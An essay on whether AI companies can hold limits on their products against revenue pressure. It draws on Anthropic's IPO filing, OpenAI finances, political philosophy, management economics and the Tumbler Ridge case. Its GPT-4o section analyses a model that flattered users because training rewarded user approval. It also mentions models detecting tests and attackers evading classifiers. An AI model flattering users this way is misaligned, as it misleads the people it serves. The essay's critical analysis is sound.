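# Whether AI developers can enforce limits on their own deployed systems against commercial incentives

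## What it means for a company to limit its own AI product

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, limit their own products by deciding what their models will refuse to do, which customers may use them, and whether a new model goes on sale. Many of these limits cost a developer little. The hard ones restrict something that earns money. For example, users may stay with a chatbot longer when it flatters them, but its maker has good reason to stop the flattery.

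The people who propose limiting an AI product usually work for the company that would lose the income. They answer to a principal, the person or body that they act for and that can overrule them, such as a chief executive over a safety team. An employee whom the principal overrules has little recourse. Whether the limit lasts therefore depends on who inside the company can stop a profitable product, and on enforcement, meaning whatever makes the company keep to the limit when breaking it would be profitable. Enforcement may come from a veto (a power, which a superior cannot simply override, to stop a release or feature), a rule, a contract, a court, or the fear of losing staff or customers.

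*Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes a hypothetical conflict that a chief executive might face. Customers expect a new model by a certain date, and the company has already reserved the computing capacity. The safety team asks for more testing, the sales team wants to ship, and the finance chief sees the quarter’s results falling short. The example correctly identifies what is in dispute. Nobody opposes safety in general, but they disagree about whether to delay one launch, and someone has to take responsibility for the revenue a delay would lose.

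### Kinds of limit and where a developer applies them

Some limits govern a model's behavior. For example, the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, or stops agreeing with a user's delusion. Product teams resist these limits partly because they change the product for everyone, including the large majority of users who would never have come to harm.

Other limits restrict who can use a model and for what, without changing the model itself. A developer can set a minimum age, prohibit certain uses by contract, or sell a capability only to customers it has vetted. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one underlying model. Anthropic offers Mythos only to organizations it has vetted through programs for cybersecurity and biomedical research, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic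 Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

Limits on release are the bluntest, since an unreleased model earns nothing from customers. Developers often have the cheaper option of releasing a model with limits on its behavior and access. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released them with additional safeguards.

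A developer can limit its product at several stages. During training, engineers reward some kinds of answer and penalize others. Before release, the developer can review the model. At Anthropic, a group called the Frontier Red Team analyzes each new model for capabilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Once a model is on sale, the developer can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message. It can add filters, including classifiers, which are separate programs that scan conversations for forbidden content. It can also ban accounts or withdraw the model.

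None of these measures works perfectly. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a review before release can miss a dangerous capability. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic has warned investors that attackers may get around its classifiers and monitoring, that someone may disable these safeguards by accident, and that its checks on customers vary by sales channel. Anthropic has also warned that it may discover a capability only after launch and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense," according to its filing, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

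Those doubts concern how well a chosen limit works, and they give little reason to think that a company cannot impose one. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their leading models as hosted services, which means the models run on servers that the developer owns or rents, and every request passes through those servers. The developer can edit a system prompt, tighten a filter or switch users back to an older model within hours, without consent from anyone outside the firm. Retraining takes longer, but the company can take the model offline in the meantime. The exception is an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters the developer has published. Anyone can then run a copy and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

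Anthropic's published rules are unusually specific about who decides on limits for a hosted model. Its safety framework, which ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final judgment on whether the risk assessment is adequate and the release plan can proceed. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' systems already pose much the same danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect a majority of the board, must also approve the risk report. Sharma considers these substantive safeguards but asks how the company would settle a disagreement among management, board and Trust, and whether the arrangement would survive the financial strain of a delay.

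Ordinarily, the executive responsible for Anthropic's revenue is also one of the two people who can stop a release. The company's legal form reduces this conflict of interest only somewhat. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. This duty allows directors to accept an expensive limit but does not require them to.

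### How revenue reaches the decision

The sums at stake are large, and Anthropic's are much better known than some others because the company reported them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including about $17 billion in the third quarter. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had also returned to an operating loss. Anthropic disclosed that its run-rate revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, was about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*).

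OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, and its revenue figures are unconfirmed. A single unnamed person told Bloomberg that third-quarter revenue was $10 billion (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, The Straits Times, 2026); OpenAI declined to comment. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter (*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, Hindustan Times, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify this (*OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, The Standard). In late September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) reported a much higher number, also from unnamed sources, but the later reports put the September level at about $50 billion. The two companies have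 historically calculated revenue differently, so comparisons between them are rough.

OpenAI's way of measuring growth can quickly make some limits look expensive. Its annualized figure combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent product usage. If a limit reduces usage for a month, the projection falls as though usage would stay lower all year. Advertising also gives OpenAI a financial reason to care about users who pay nothing. The company began selling advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026, reached $3 billion in annualized revenue from them, and plans a wider rollout. Advertisers pay for users' attention, so a change that shortens conversations can reduce income even if nobody cancels a subscription.

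Anthropic focuses mainly on businesses, so it has less need of idle conversation, but it too has a commercial interest in pleasing individuals. It describes them to investors as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people try Claude on their own and then press their employers to buy it. Two enterprise customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, The New Republic reports, and around 250 customers brought in at least $10 million each over twelve months. A limit that offends one of these customers therefore puts a large amount of revenue at risk. It can also reduce sales to customers whom the limit doesn't affect. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for certain purposes, the company warned investors that the dispute could lead other buyers to delay or forgo purchases.

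Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Applied to the first nine months of the year, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, which is roughly what enforcement would cost the company. Cutting these customers off would probably be a smaller sacrifice than that suggests, because they likely include rival laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in getting rid of those.

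Fixed costs add to the pressure because they do not fall when sales do. Many of Anthropic's bills are fixed, while its customers mostly pay for what they consume. It has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Sharma proposes that before anyone approves a launch, a finance chief work out which computing bills would continue during a 90-day delay, what the company would still owe its customers, and what would happen to cash, forecasts and pay. The company would still sell its older models during the delay, so it would lose only the additional revenue from the new one.

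Judging by their finances, OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to limit their products. OpenAI says it ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion even before its share sale. The pressure comes more from investors' expectations. According to an unconfirmed account in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. It also recently had to shrink a funding round and lower the valuation it sought. A company in that position needs a good growth figure for the next round. Before Anthropic's listing, Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* urged investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models.

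Competition from rivals is the last route, and the one executives cite most readily in public. Customers can switch, and OpenAI regained ground in the third quarter with new models and aggressive price cuts while Anthropic's growth slowed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for AI developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The argument from competition has force because a firm that stops alone may lose business without making the technology any safer. But any firm can make this argument at any time, including one that would not have stopped anyway.

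### Three ways a limit fails

A limit can fail because the company never adopts it, as when a superior rejects an employee's proposal and the product ships as planned. The company may also adopt a limit but not apply it. For example, it might launch a product without the test its policy requires, or leave an account open after its user breaks the rules. Or it may apply the limit, see what it costs, and later withdraw it.

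Limits can fail in different ways, and each calls for a different remedy. If nobody with authority will adopt a limit, the people proposing it need more power, perhaps a veto. If everyone has accepted a limit but no one checks compliance, more power does little, and monitoring and penalties matter more. If a company withdraws a limit under pressure, the limit needs backing that current managers cannot undo on their own, such as a contract or a law.

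It can be difficult to tell the failures apart from outside. Anthropic took billions of dollars from customers who broke its terms of service, which looks like a limit it adopted but did not apply, though it may have detected many of the violations late. A percentage in a prospectus does not show how much it knew when it took the money. It can also be unclear why a company withdrew a limit. The company may have been losing sales, or the limit may have been blocking harmless requests and engineers had built something better. The stated reason and the timing are both evidence, but neither is conclusive.

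### Comparing the cases

Seven cases from 2023 to 2026 show limits under commercial pressure. They concern OpenAI’s flattering GPT-4o model, companion chatbots for teenagers at Meta and Character.AI, image editing by xAI’s Grok, Anthropic’s pledge to pause development, the power of OpenAI’s board, OpenAI’s handling of warnings and pauses in 2026, and Anthropic’s refusal of certain military uses. The same five questions apply to each:

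1. Who proposed the limit?
2. Who could overrule them?
3. What did the limit cost, or what did the company expect it to cost?
4. What happened?
5. What made the limit hold or fail?

Political scientists call this method structured, focused comparison. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) used it to compare six arrangements for governing AI, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of leading AI laboratories, asking the same six questions about each. This makes it harder to explain each case by its most vivid feature, but it can't isolate causes as an experiment can. The most capable AI systems in Rost's sample also tended to have the weakest institutions around them, and Rost concedes that six cases cannot separate capability from weak institutions as explanations. The fifth question above has the same problem. When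 a company restores a limit after a lawsuit, bad press and a regulator's threat, all within a month, the order of events rarely shows which of them led the company to act.

The selection of cases is a more serious problem. Outsiders hear about a limit when somebody sues, leaks a document, resigns in protest or issues a press release. They don't hear about it when a product manager drops a lucrative feature at a planning meeting because a colleague pointed out that it would hurt people. Open conflict is therefore overrepresented among known cases, and the share of them that ended badly can't be used to estimate how often developers restrain themselves. The hidden cases did not necessarily end better, because an employee whose proposed limit was rejected and who let the matter drop also leaves no public trace.

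## Advisers and employees whose principals forbid reform

Long before technology companies existed, writers on government debated whether an adviser with good ideas should serve a king who benefits from bad ones. Economists and sociologists have since studied much the same problem among employees whose companies overrule them.

### Counsel at court

In *Utopia* (1516), Thomas More gives the two sides to a traveler named Raphael Hythloday and a character named after himself. The character More urges Hythloday to put his knowledge at a king's service. In reply, Hythloday imagines himself in the French king's council while the ministers discuss how to keep Milan and recover Naples. He would tell the king to leave Italy alone, because France is already more than one man can govern well.

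He then imagines a council on royal finances. One minister wants to raise the value of coin when the king has debts to pay and lower it when revenue is due. Another wants to revive forgotten laws so the king can fine people for breaking them. Hythloday would recommend the law of the Macarians, an invented people whose king swears when he takes the throne that he will never hold more than a thousand pounds of gold. Both men agree that neither council would listen to him.

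Hythloday's argument against serving has four premises:

1. The king and his ministers ignore, mock or dismiss anyone who opposes their main aims.
2. Anyone who agrees with them helps to carry out bad policy.
3. There is no safe position in between, because a court treats silence or cool approval as a sign of disloyalty.
4. Bad company either corrupts an honest adviser or leaves him sharing the blame for what others do.

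He concludes that a good man can achieve nothing at court and should stay away. The character More's argument is shorter:

1. Advice that its hearers are certain to reject does no good, however true it is.
2. An adviser who chooses his moment and his words can still influence some decisions.
3. When nobody can obtain a good policy, a less bad one is worth having.

The adviser should therefore stay and manage things so that they go "as little ill as possible," just as sailors stay with a ship in a storm even though they can't control the winds.

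The main question is whether a court leaves advisers room for quiet obstruction, and the answer may differ from one court to another. Hythloday's own evidence is mixed. He has just described how a cardinal's courtiers despised his proposal until they noticed that the cardinal did not dislike it, and then praised it. He tells the story to show how little courtiers would value him or his advice, but it also shows an outsider's proposal doing well because the man in charge was open to it. His imagined councils are harder cases because they discuss war and taxation, the things those kings want most. An adviser might be powerless over these and still have some influence over lesser matters.

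The character More's position is hard to check. An adviser who stays can point to the policies he softened, but he can't observe what would have happened without him, and his salary gives him a reason to think himself useful. The real More entered Henry VIII's service soon after writing the book. He later refused to swear an oath connected with the king's break from Rome and kept silent about his reasons. Henry's court did not accept his silence, and he was executed in 1535.

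Han Fei, a Chinese political thinker of the third century BC, worried less about whether to serve than about how to survive it. His argument, in the *Han Feizi*, comes to this:

1. A ruler judges advice by how he feels about the adviser and by whether it suits his own wishes, so true advice can still get a man killed.
2. The ruler's feelings change, and eventually he dies.
3. Reform takes power and income from ministers, who will retaliate once the reformer loses his protector.

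Knowing the right policy is easier than recommending it without being distrusted. In one of Han Fei's stories, a rich man's wall collapses in the rain, and both his son and an elderly neighbor warn him that thieves will get in. After thieves rob him, the family praises the son for his wisdom but suspects the neighbor of the theft.

Han Fei uses two of his examples, both real reformers, to explain why nobody dares to propose reform. Wu Qi persuaded the king of Chu to confiscate the titles and stipends of hereditary lords after the third generation and to abolish unnecessary offices. The king died a year later, and the men of Chu tore Wu Qi apart. Lord Shang gave the state of Qin a strict legal code, and he too died horribly after the death of his duke.

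A reform can also outlive the reformer. Qin kept Lord Shang's laws after his death and grew rich, though Chu dropped Wu Qi's policies. But Lord Shang's laws had strengthened the ruler and filled his treasury, so the next ruler had good reason to keep them. The next chief executive of a company has no such reason to keep a limit that costs it money.

Han Fei advises appealing to the ruler's interests. He says an adviser who wants to stop a dangerous policy should warn that it invites moral censure and hint that it will also harm the ruler personally. This probably works better than moral argument alone, but an adviser who has defended a restriction because it serves the ruler's interests has little left to argue once it no longer does. Han Fei also warned rulers that a king who lends his ministers even a little of his power will end up beneath them. A chief executive who followed that advice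 would never give a safety team authority over any decision.

### Leaving, objecting and deciding

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), studied what people do when an organization they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at once, which gives complaint some time to work. Hythloday recommends never entering a king's service, which is a form of exit, and the character More recommends voice.

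Hirschman mainly argued that exit and voice affect each other. Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality leave first, and those who remain complain less. AI developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, so a threat to resign can influence managers. The same competition makes it easy for a dissatisfied safety researcher to find another job, and each departure removes somebody who would have objected next time. A resignation also puts little pressure on managers who saw the employee as an obstacle.

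He was skeptical of insiders who stay to limit the damage. Writing about the Vietnam War, he described how officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the war came to have an accepted role as dissenters. Their colleagues expected their objections, heard them politely and discounted them in advance. The doubters could tell themselves that they had spoken up. Hythloday had predicted that a court would punish half-hearted support, but these officials' colleagues tolerated it and could then say that they had listened to every view.

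"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. For example, a chief executive may have the right to release any model she likes but no time to study them all. If her safety team tells her that one is dangerous, and she believes the team wants roughly what she wants, she will usually accept its advice. The team's information then gives it real authority, although she keeps the formal authority.

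The team can lose its real authority in two ways. The chief executive may learn enough to decide for herself, or she may conclude that the team's aims differ too much from hers for its advice to be useful. Both become more likely as a product earns more, because executives watch their largest source of income closely and because a cautious recommendation costs more to follow. A safety team may therefore have considerable influence over minor products but very little over the main one.

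### When a promise not to overrule will last

Executives sometimes promise to leave a decision to a subordinate. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a firm cannot delegate more firmly than this. Formal authority stays at the top because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. The subordinate can have only informal authority, which rests on the boss's promise not to interfere. No court will enforce that promise, and it lasts only while the boss finds it worth keeping.

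A boss might make such a promise because people work harder on a decision that they expect to stand. A safety researcher who thinks that her findings can stop a launch has more reason to look for problems, and more reason to stay at the company. If the boss breaks the promise, subordinates stop believing it and these benefits disappear. In simplified notation, the boss keeps the promise as long as

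G ≤ (K − B) / r

Here G is the largest one-time gain she could make by overruling a subordinate. K is what each year is worth to her while she keeps the promise, and B is what each year is worth after she breaks it. The discount rate r measures how much less she values money next year than money now. Dividing a yearly benefit by r gives the present value of receiving it every year from then on.

The condition uses the largest gain because the promise has to hold when breaking it is most tempting. A chief executive's acceptance of twenty vetoes that cost the company little is very weak evidence of how she will respond to one that costs it a lot.

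Suppose a chief executive has promised her safety team the final decision on launches. The most expensive objection the team is likely to raise would delay a feature for a year, and that feature brings in a tenth of the product's revenue. Keeping the promise is worth $20 million a year to the company, because good researchers stay and the team catches faults before customers do. The discount rate is 20 percent, which is high because she may leave her job or a competitor may overtake the company. These figures are illustrative.

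| | Smaller product | Ten times the revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $500 million | $5 billion |
| Largest gain from overruling the team | $50 million | $500 million |
| Yearly benefit of keeping the promise | $20 million | $20 million |
| Present value of that benefit | $100 million | $100 million |
| Does the promise hold? | Yes | No |

The chief executive made the promise sincerely, when keeping it cost little. It became too expensive to keep as the product grew, though nobody's character changed between the two columns. With these numbers, the promise fails once revenue passes $1 billion.

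This result assumes that the benefit stays at $20 million a year while revenue grows. At the larger revenue, the promise holds only if the benefit is at least $100 million a year. If the benefit also grew tenfold, its present value would be $1 billion and the promise would hold. Some of the benefit probably does grow with the business, since a company with more users has more to lose from a scandal or lawsuit. The part that comes from keeping a few dozen researchers happy probably grows much less. Whether promises survive growth therefore depends largely on how much outsiders can make a company lose when it causes harm.

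A chief executive who expected to leave soon and discounted at 40 percent would value the benefit at $50 million, just enough to keep the promise at the smaller revenue. A permanent ban is harder to sustain than a delay. If the team wanted to remove the feature for good, the company would lose $50 million every year to obtain a benefit of $20 million, and it would break the promise even at the smaller revenue.

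Baker and his co-authors add that a boss's temptation to break her word depends on what she knows. If she can't tell which vetoes will harm her most, she has to weigh the average harm, but if she can tell, she is free to keep her word only when the harm is small. Before adopting a restriction, AI developers can often use an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product and compares their behavior, to estimate how much usage they would lose.

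The model assumes that the company and its chief executive have the same interests, although her bonus may depend on this year's sales. It also assumes that subordinates find out when she breaks the promise and that they respond. It leaves out the possibility that a chief executive can avoid an open breach by rewriting the promise to exclude the expensive decisions, while the team keeps its say over everything else.

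### What ethics staff report

Two groups of researchers have interviewed the people who propose limits inside technology companies. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, spoke to 17 people at established companies with more than 1,000 employees that were based in California or had a large office there. Most led teams and had job descriptions that included responsibility for ethics. The researchers also attended meetings and drew on earlier fieldwork. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked on AI ethics, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

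Neither group faced the hostility that Hythloday described at court. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that product teams were mostly agreeable and happy to help. Problems arose later, when someone had to spend money or change a schedule. One former ethics worker at a large company said no vice president wanted to champion a team that got in the way of someone else's launch. Ethics staff generally could not order changes, so they relied on persuasion, personal contacts and tact. Meta's safety staff, who objected to parts of the company's companion chatbots, also depended on executives' support.

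The interviews support much of what Han Fei wrote about persuasion. One woman who had done ethics work at several companies said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers. She told them she was there to help them make a better product. Someone interviewed by Metcalf and colleagues said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Such arguments worked when a restriction did improve the product. They were less useful to James, a participant in the study by Ali and colleagues. As an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, he had to find evidence for slowing its products down.

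James's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by limiting it. He never saw anyone prove this while he was there. The company got engagement figures automatically but did not collect good data on harm, so the feature stayed by default. OpenAI's testers faced a similar imbalance before OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o.

Metcalf and colleagues describe people who adjust their proposals in advance. Their interviewees felt pressure to choose practices that would not hurt the company's results, and many confined themselves to what they thought the market would allow. One executive complained that following rules that "kind of don't even exist" would put a company at a disadvantage. When employees don't make expensive proposals, their superiors don't have to reject any, so managers and ethics staff appear to outsiders to agree.

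Reorganizations undo what persuasion achieves. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. If a manager promises to respect a team's judgment and is then replaced, the new manager can drop the promise without feeling that he has broken his word. In the model, frequent reorganization raises the discount rate because neither side expects the relationship to last.

Employees who object bear the risks themselves. A worker whom Ali and colleagues call Dave had started the AI ethics program at his previous company. He left because he expected that he would eventually have to tell a team to cancel a launch, or blow the whistle, without protection. Others feared for their promotions, which depended on launches and usage figures. Many interviewees said the risk was greater for colleagues from marginalized backgrounds.

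Some evidence also supports the character More's position. Several people said that product teams readily accepted suggestions when the teams asked for advice early, before engineers had trained a model and managers had set a date. A minority worked at companies with compulsory impact assessments, where sensitive projects automatically went to a committee for approval. They usually liked this arrangement, which meant that no one had to volunteer to hold up a project.

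Both studies rely on ethics workers' own accounts, and these workers may overrate their proposals. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or their employers' legal advice, so the people with the most serious stories may be missing. Most of the interviewees worked on fairness and similar problems at large firms, before chatbots became a major source of revenue. The studies are good evidence of how employees lose arguments over limits, but neither counts how many proposals companies accepted or rejected, so they are poor evidence of how often employees lose.

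### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had spent several days describing scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the account. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, citing the Wall Street Journal, some of them thought the messages pointed to a real threat and wanted to tell the Canadian authorities. Others doubted that the case met the standard for calling the police. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and the company banned the account.

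On February 10, 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, allegedly killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Six of them died at a secondary school. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed to Castanet that OpenAI contacted them only after the shootings (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*).

The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI said it refers a user to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had found no credible or imminent planning in this case. Staff disagreement went beyond this one account. Mint, also citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting that summer at which employees from investigations, operations, product policy and legal reviewed about ten cases to settle the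 criteria.

The investigators wanted to refer far more users than the 15 to 30 OpenAI typically reported each year. The legal team argued for more user privacy, a view that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had reportedly expressed inside the company. The company also cited the distress that unannounced police visits cause young people and their families.

The theory fits this case badly, even though it looks like an employer overruling its safety staff to protect a product. OpenAI gained almost nothing directly by overruling the investigators, since one call to the Canadian police would not have affected ChatGPT's revenue. It also banned the user, and so lost a customer. Leaders could have given way with little financial loss, which suggests that money was not the whole explanation.

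OpenAI's leaders may have cared about the precedent. People tell ChatGPT things they would not tell a friend, and some might stop if they learned that the company regularly passed conversations to the police. A policy of frequent referrals could then reduce usage even though a single referral would not. But a company that sincerely valued its users' privacy would make the same choice, so we can't tell from the decision alone whether the leaders acted on principle or commercial interest. A case in which protecting privacy cost the company money would be a clearer test.

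In Aghion and Tirole's account, subordinates gain real authority by knowing more than their superior. The reviewers who had read the messages did know more than the leaders, but they disagreed, so leaders had to choose between their conclusions. That choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. Staff also debated the case of a teenager in Texas who role-played a shooting at his school for hours, uploading a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. Leaders declined to report him too, and as far as employees know he has not hurt anyone.

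It is unclear what a referral would have achieved. Police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had at one point temporarily removed firearms. A report of the conversations might have prompted them to do more, or they might have filed it without acting.

Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that plaintiffs in later lawsuits blame the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. They claim the team rejected recommendations to alert the police because it was worried about the company's image. OpenAI denies the allegation, which is so far unproven. If it is true, the people with the final say were responsible for the company's reputation, and privacy was used to justify a decision made to protect that reputation.

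OpenAI now says it would refer the same account to the police under its revised protocol, and Altman apologized to the town in a letter. The investigators had asked for more referrals the summer before but had not persuaded the leadership. The company changed its protocol after eight people had died and the public had learned about the internal debate. New information and outside pressure arrived together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

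The victims' families had filed seven lawsuits by the time of Mint's report. In September 2026 the government of British Columbia also sued OpenAI in California over the failure to warn police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports an accusation that the company never delivered the safety reforms it had promised after the shooting. If these cases reach document discovery, internal messages could show who made the decision in June 2025 and the reasons they gave.

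## GPT-4o: a flattering model released, withdrawn, restored and retired

Reporting one user to the Canadian police would have cost OpenAI almost nothing in sales, but making ChatGPT less flattering would have cost more, because people came back more often to a version that flattered them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. The company replaced GPT-4o in August, brought it back when paying customers protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

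### The release of HH

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, recalls colleagues asking him why it would matter whether people used ChatGPT (*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). By April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

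That month engineers built many versions of an update to GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They compared these in an A/B test with some users, and a version known internally as HH performed best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH. One member said the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's Model Spec, the published document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But Model Behavior could only advise, and OpenAI released HH anyway.

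Accounts differ over how clear the warning was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concedes that it launched the update because test users liked it, although some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off." It says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy internally but didn't mention it in their test results. The leaders overruled a specific warning if they knew about the channel, but their mistake is easier to understand if they had only a vague unease to weigh against good numbers.

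The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

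The previous version, called GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT sycophantic and annoying. OpenAI didn't revert to an earlier version because it would have lost GG's improvements in math, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model for another three months.

### How user feedback weakened the restraint on flattery

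OpenAI updates ChatGPT by training an existing model further. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Engineers choose how much weight each signal gets.

For HH, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

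This can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan and the model writes a candid answer and a flattering one. The primary signal favors the candid answer, but user feedback favors the flattering one.

| | Primary score | User-feedback score | Total with 20% weight on feedback | Total with 40% weight on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
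| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Both answers stay the same across the last two columns, but the flattering one has the higher total once feedback counts for more than a third of it. Training then pushes the model toward flattery across millions of conversations.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that other changes, including better use of memory, may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

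The A/B test was unlikely to catch the mistake because it relied on much the same information as training. OpenAI counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, asked users which of two answers they preferred, and tracked how much they used ChatGPT. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too. Tests that didn't involve users, including tests of the model's behavior, generally had good results, but none tracked sycophancy. The only warning came from the Model Behavior team, and OpenAI gave it less weight than the test results.

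No other test blocked the release. OpenAI's launch-blocking tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. Sycophancy harms well-meaning users, who may be enjoying the conversation. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

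### Rewarding what can be measured

Economists have a general account of why organizations neglect what they don't measure. In "Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom ask how a principal should pay an agent who divides her effort among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure.

In the simplest version, the agent has two equally tiring tasks, and the principal can pay a bonus for results on only the measured one. However small the bonus is, she spends all her time on that task because she gains nothing from working on the other. Without a bonus, she has no reason to favor either task. If she doesn't mind a moderate amount of work, she will do that much for her salary and divide it as the principal asks.

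A bonus can therefore make the principal worse off even if it makes the agent work harder. Suppose that an hour spent on growth earns a company $1,000, and that 50 hours of checking prevent a failure that would cost $100,000. A salaried team works 100 hours, splits them evenly between growth and checking, and earns the company $50,000. A team with a growth bonus works 120 hours, all on growth. It earns $120,000, but the failure costs $100,000, which leaves the company with $20,000 before it pays the bonus.

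Most tasks compete less completely than this. If the agent still does some of each, the best bonus in Holmström and Milgrom's model is

b = (V₁ − kV₂) / (1 + ρ)

V₁ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, and V₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. For each extra unit of measured effort, the agent drops k units of unmeasured effort. The term ρ is larger when the measurement is noisy and the agent dislikes risk. The bonus should shrink as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable, and if kV₂ is greater than V₁, the principal should pay no bonus. When the two kinds of work help each other, k is negative and the bonus should be larger.

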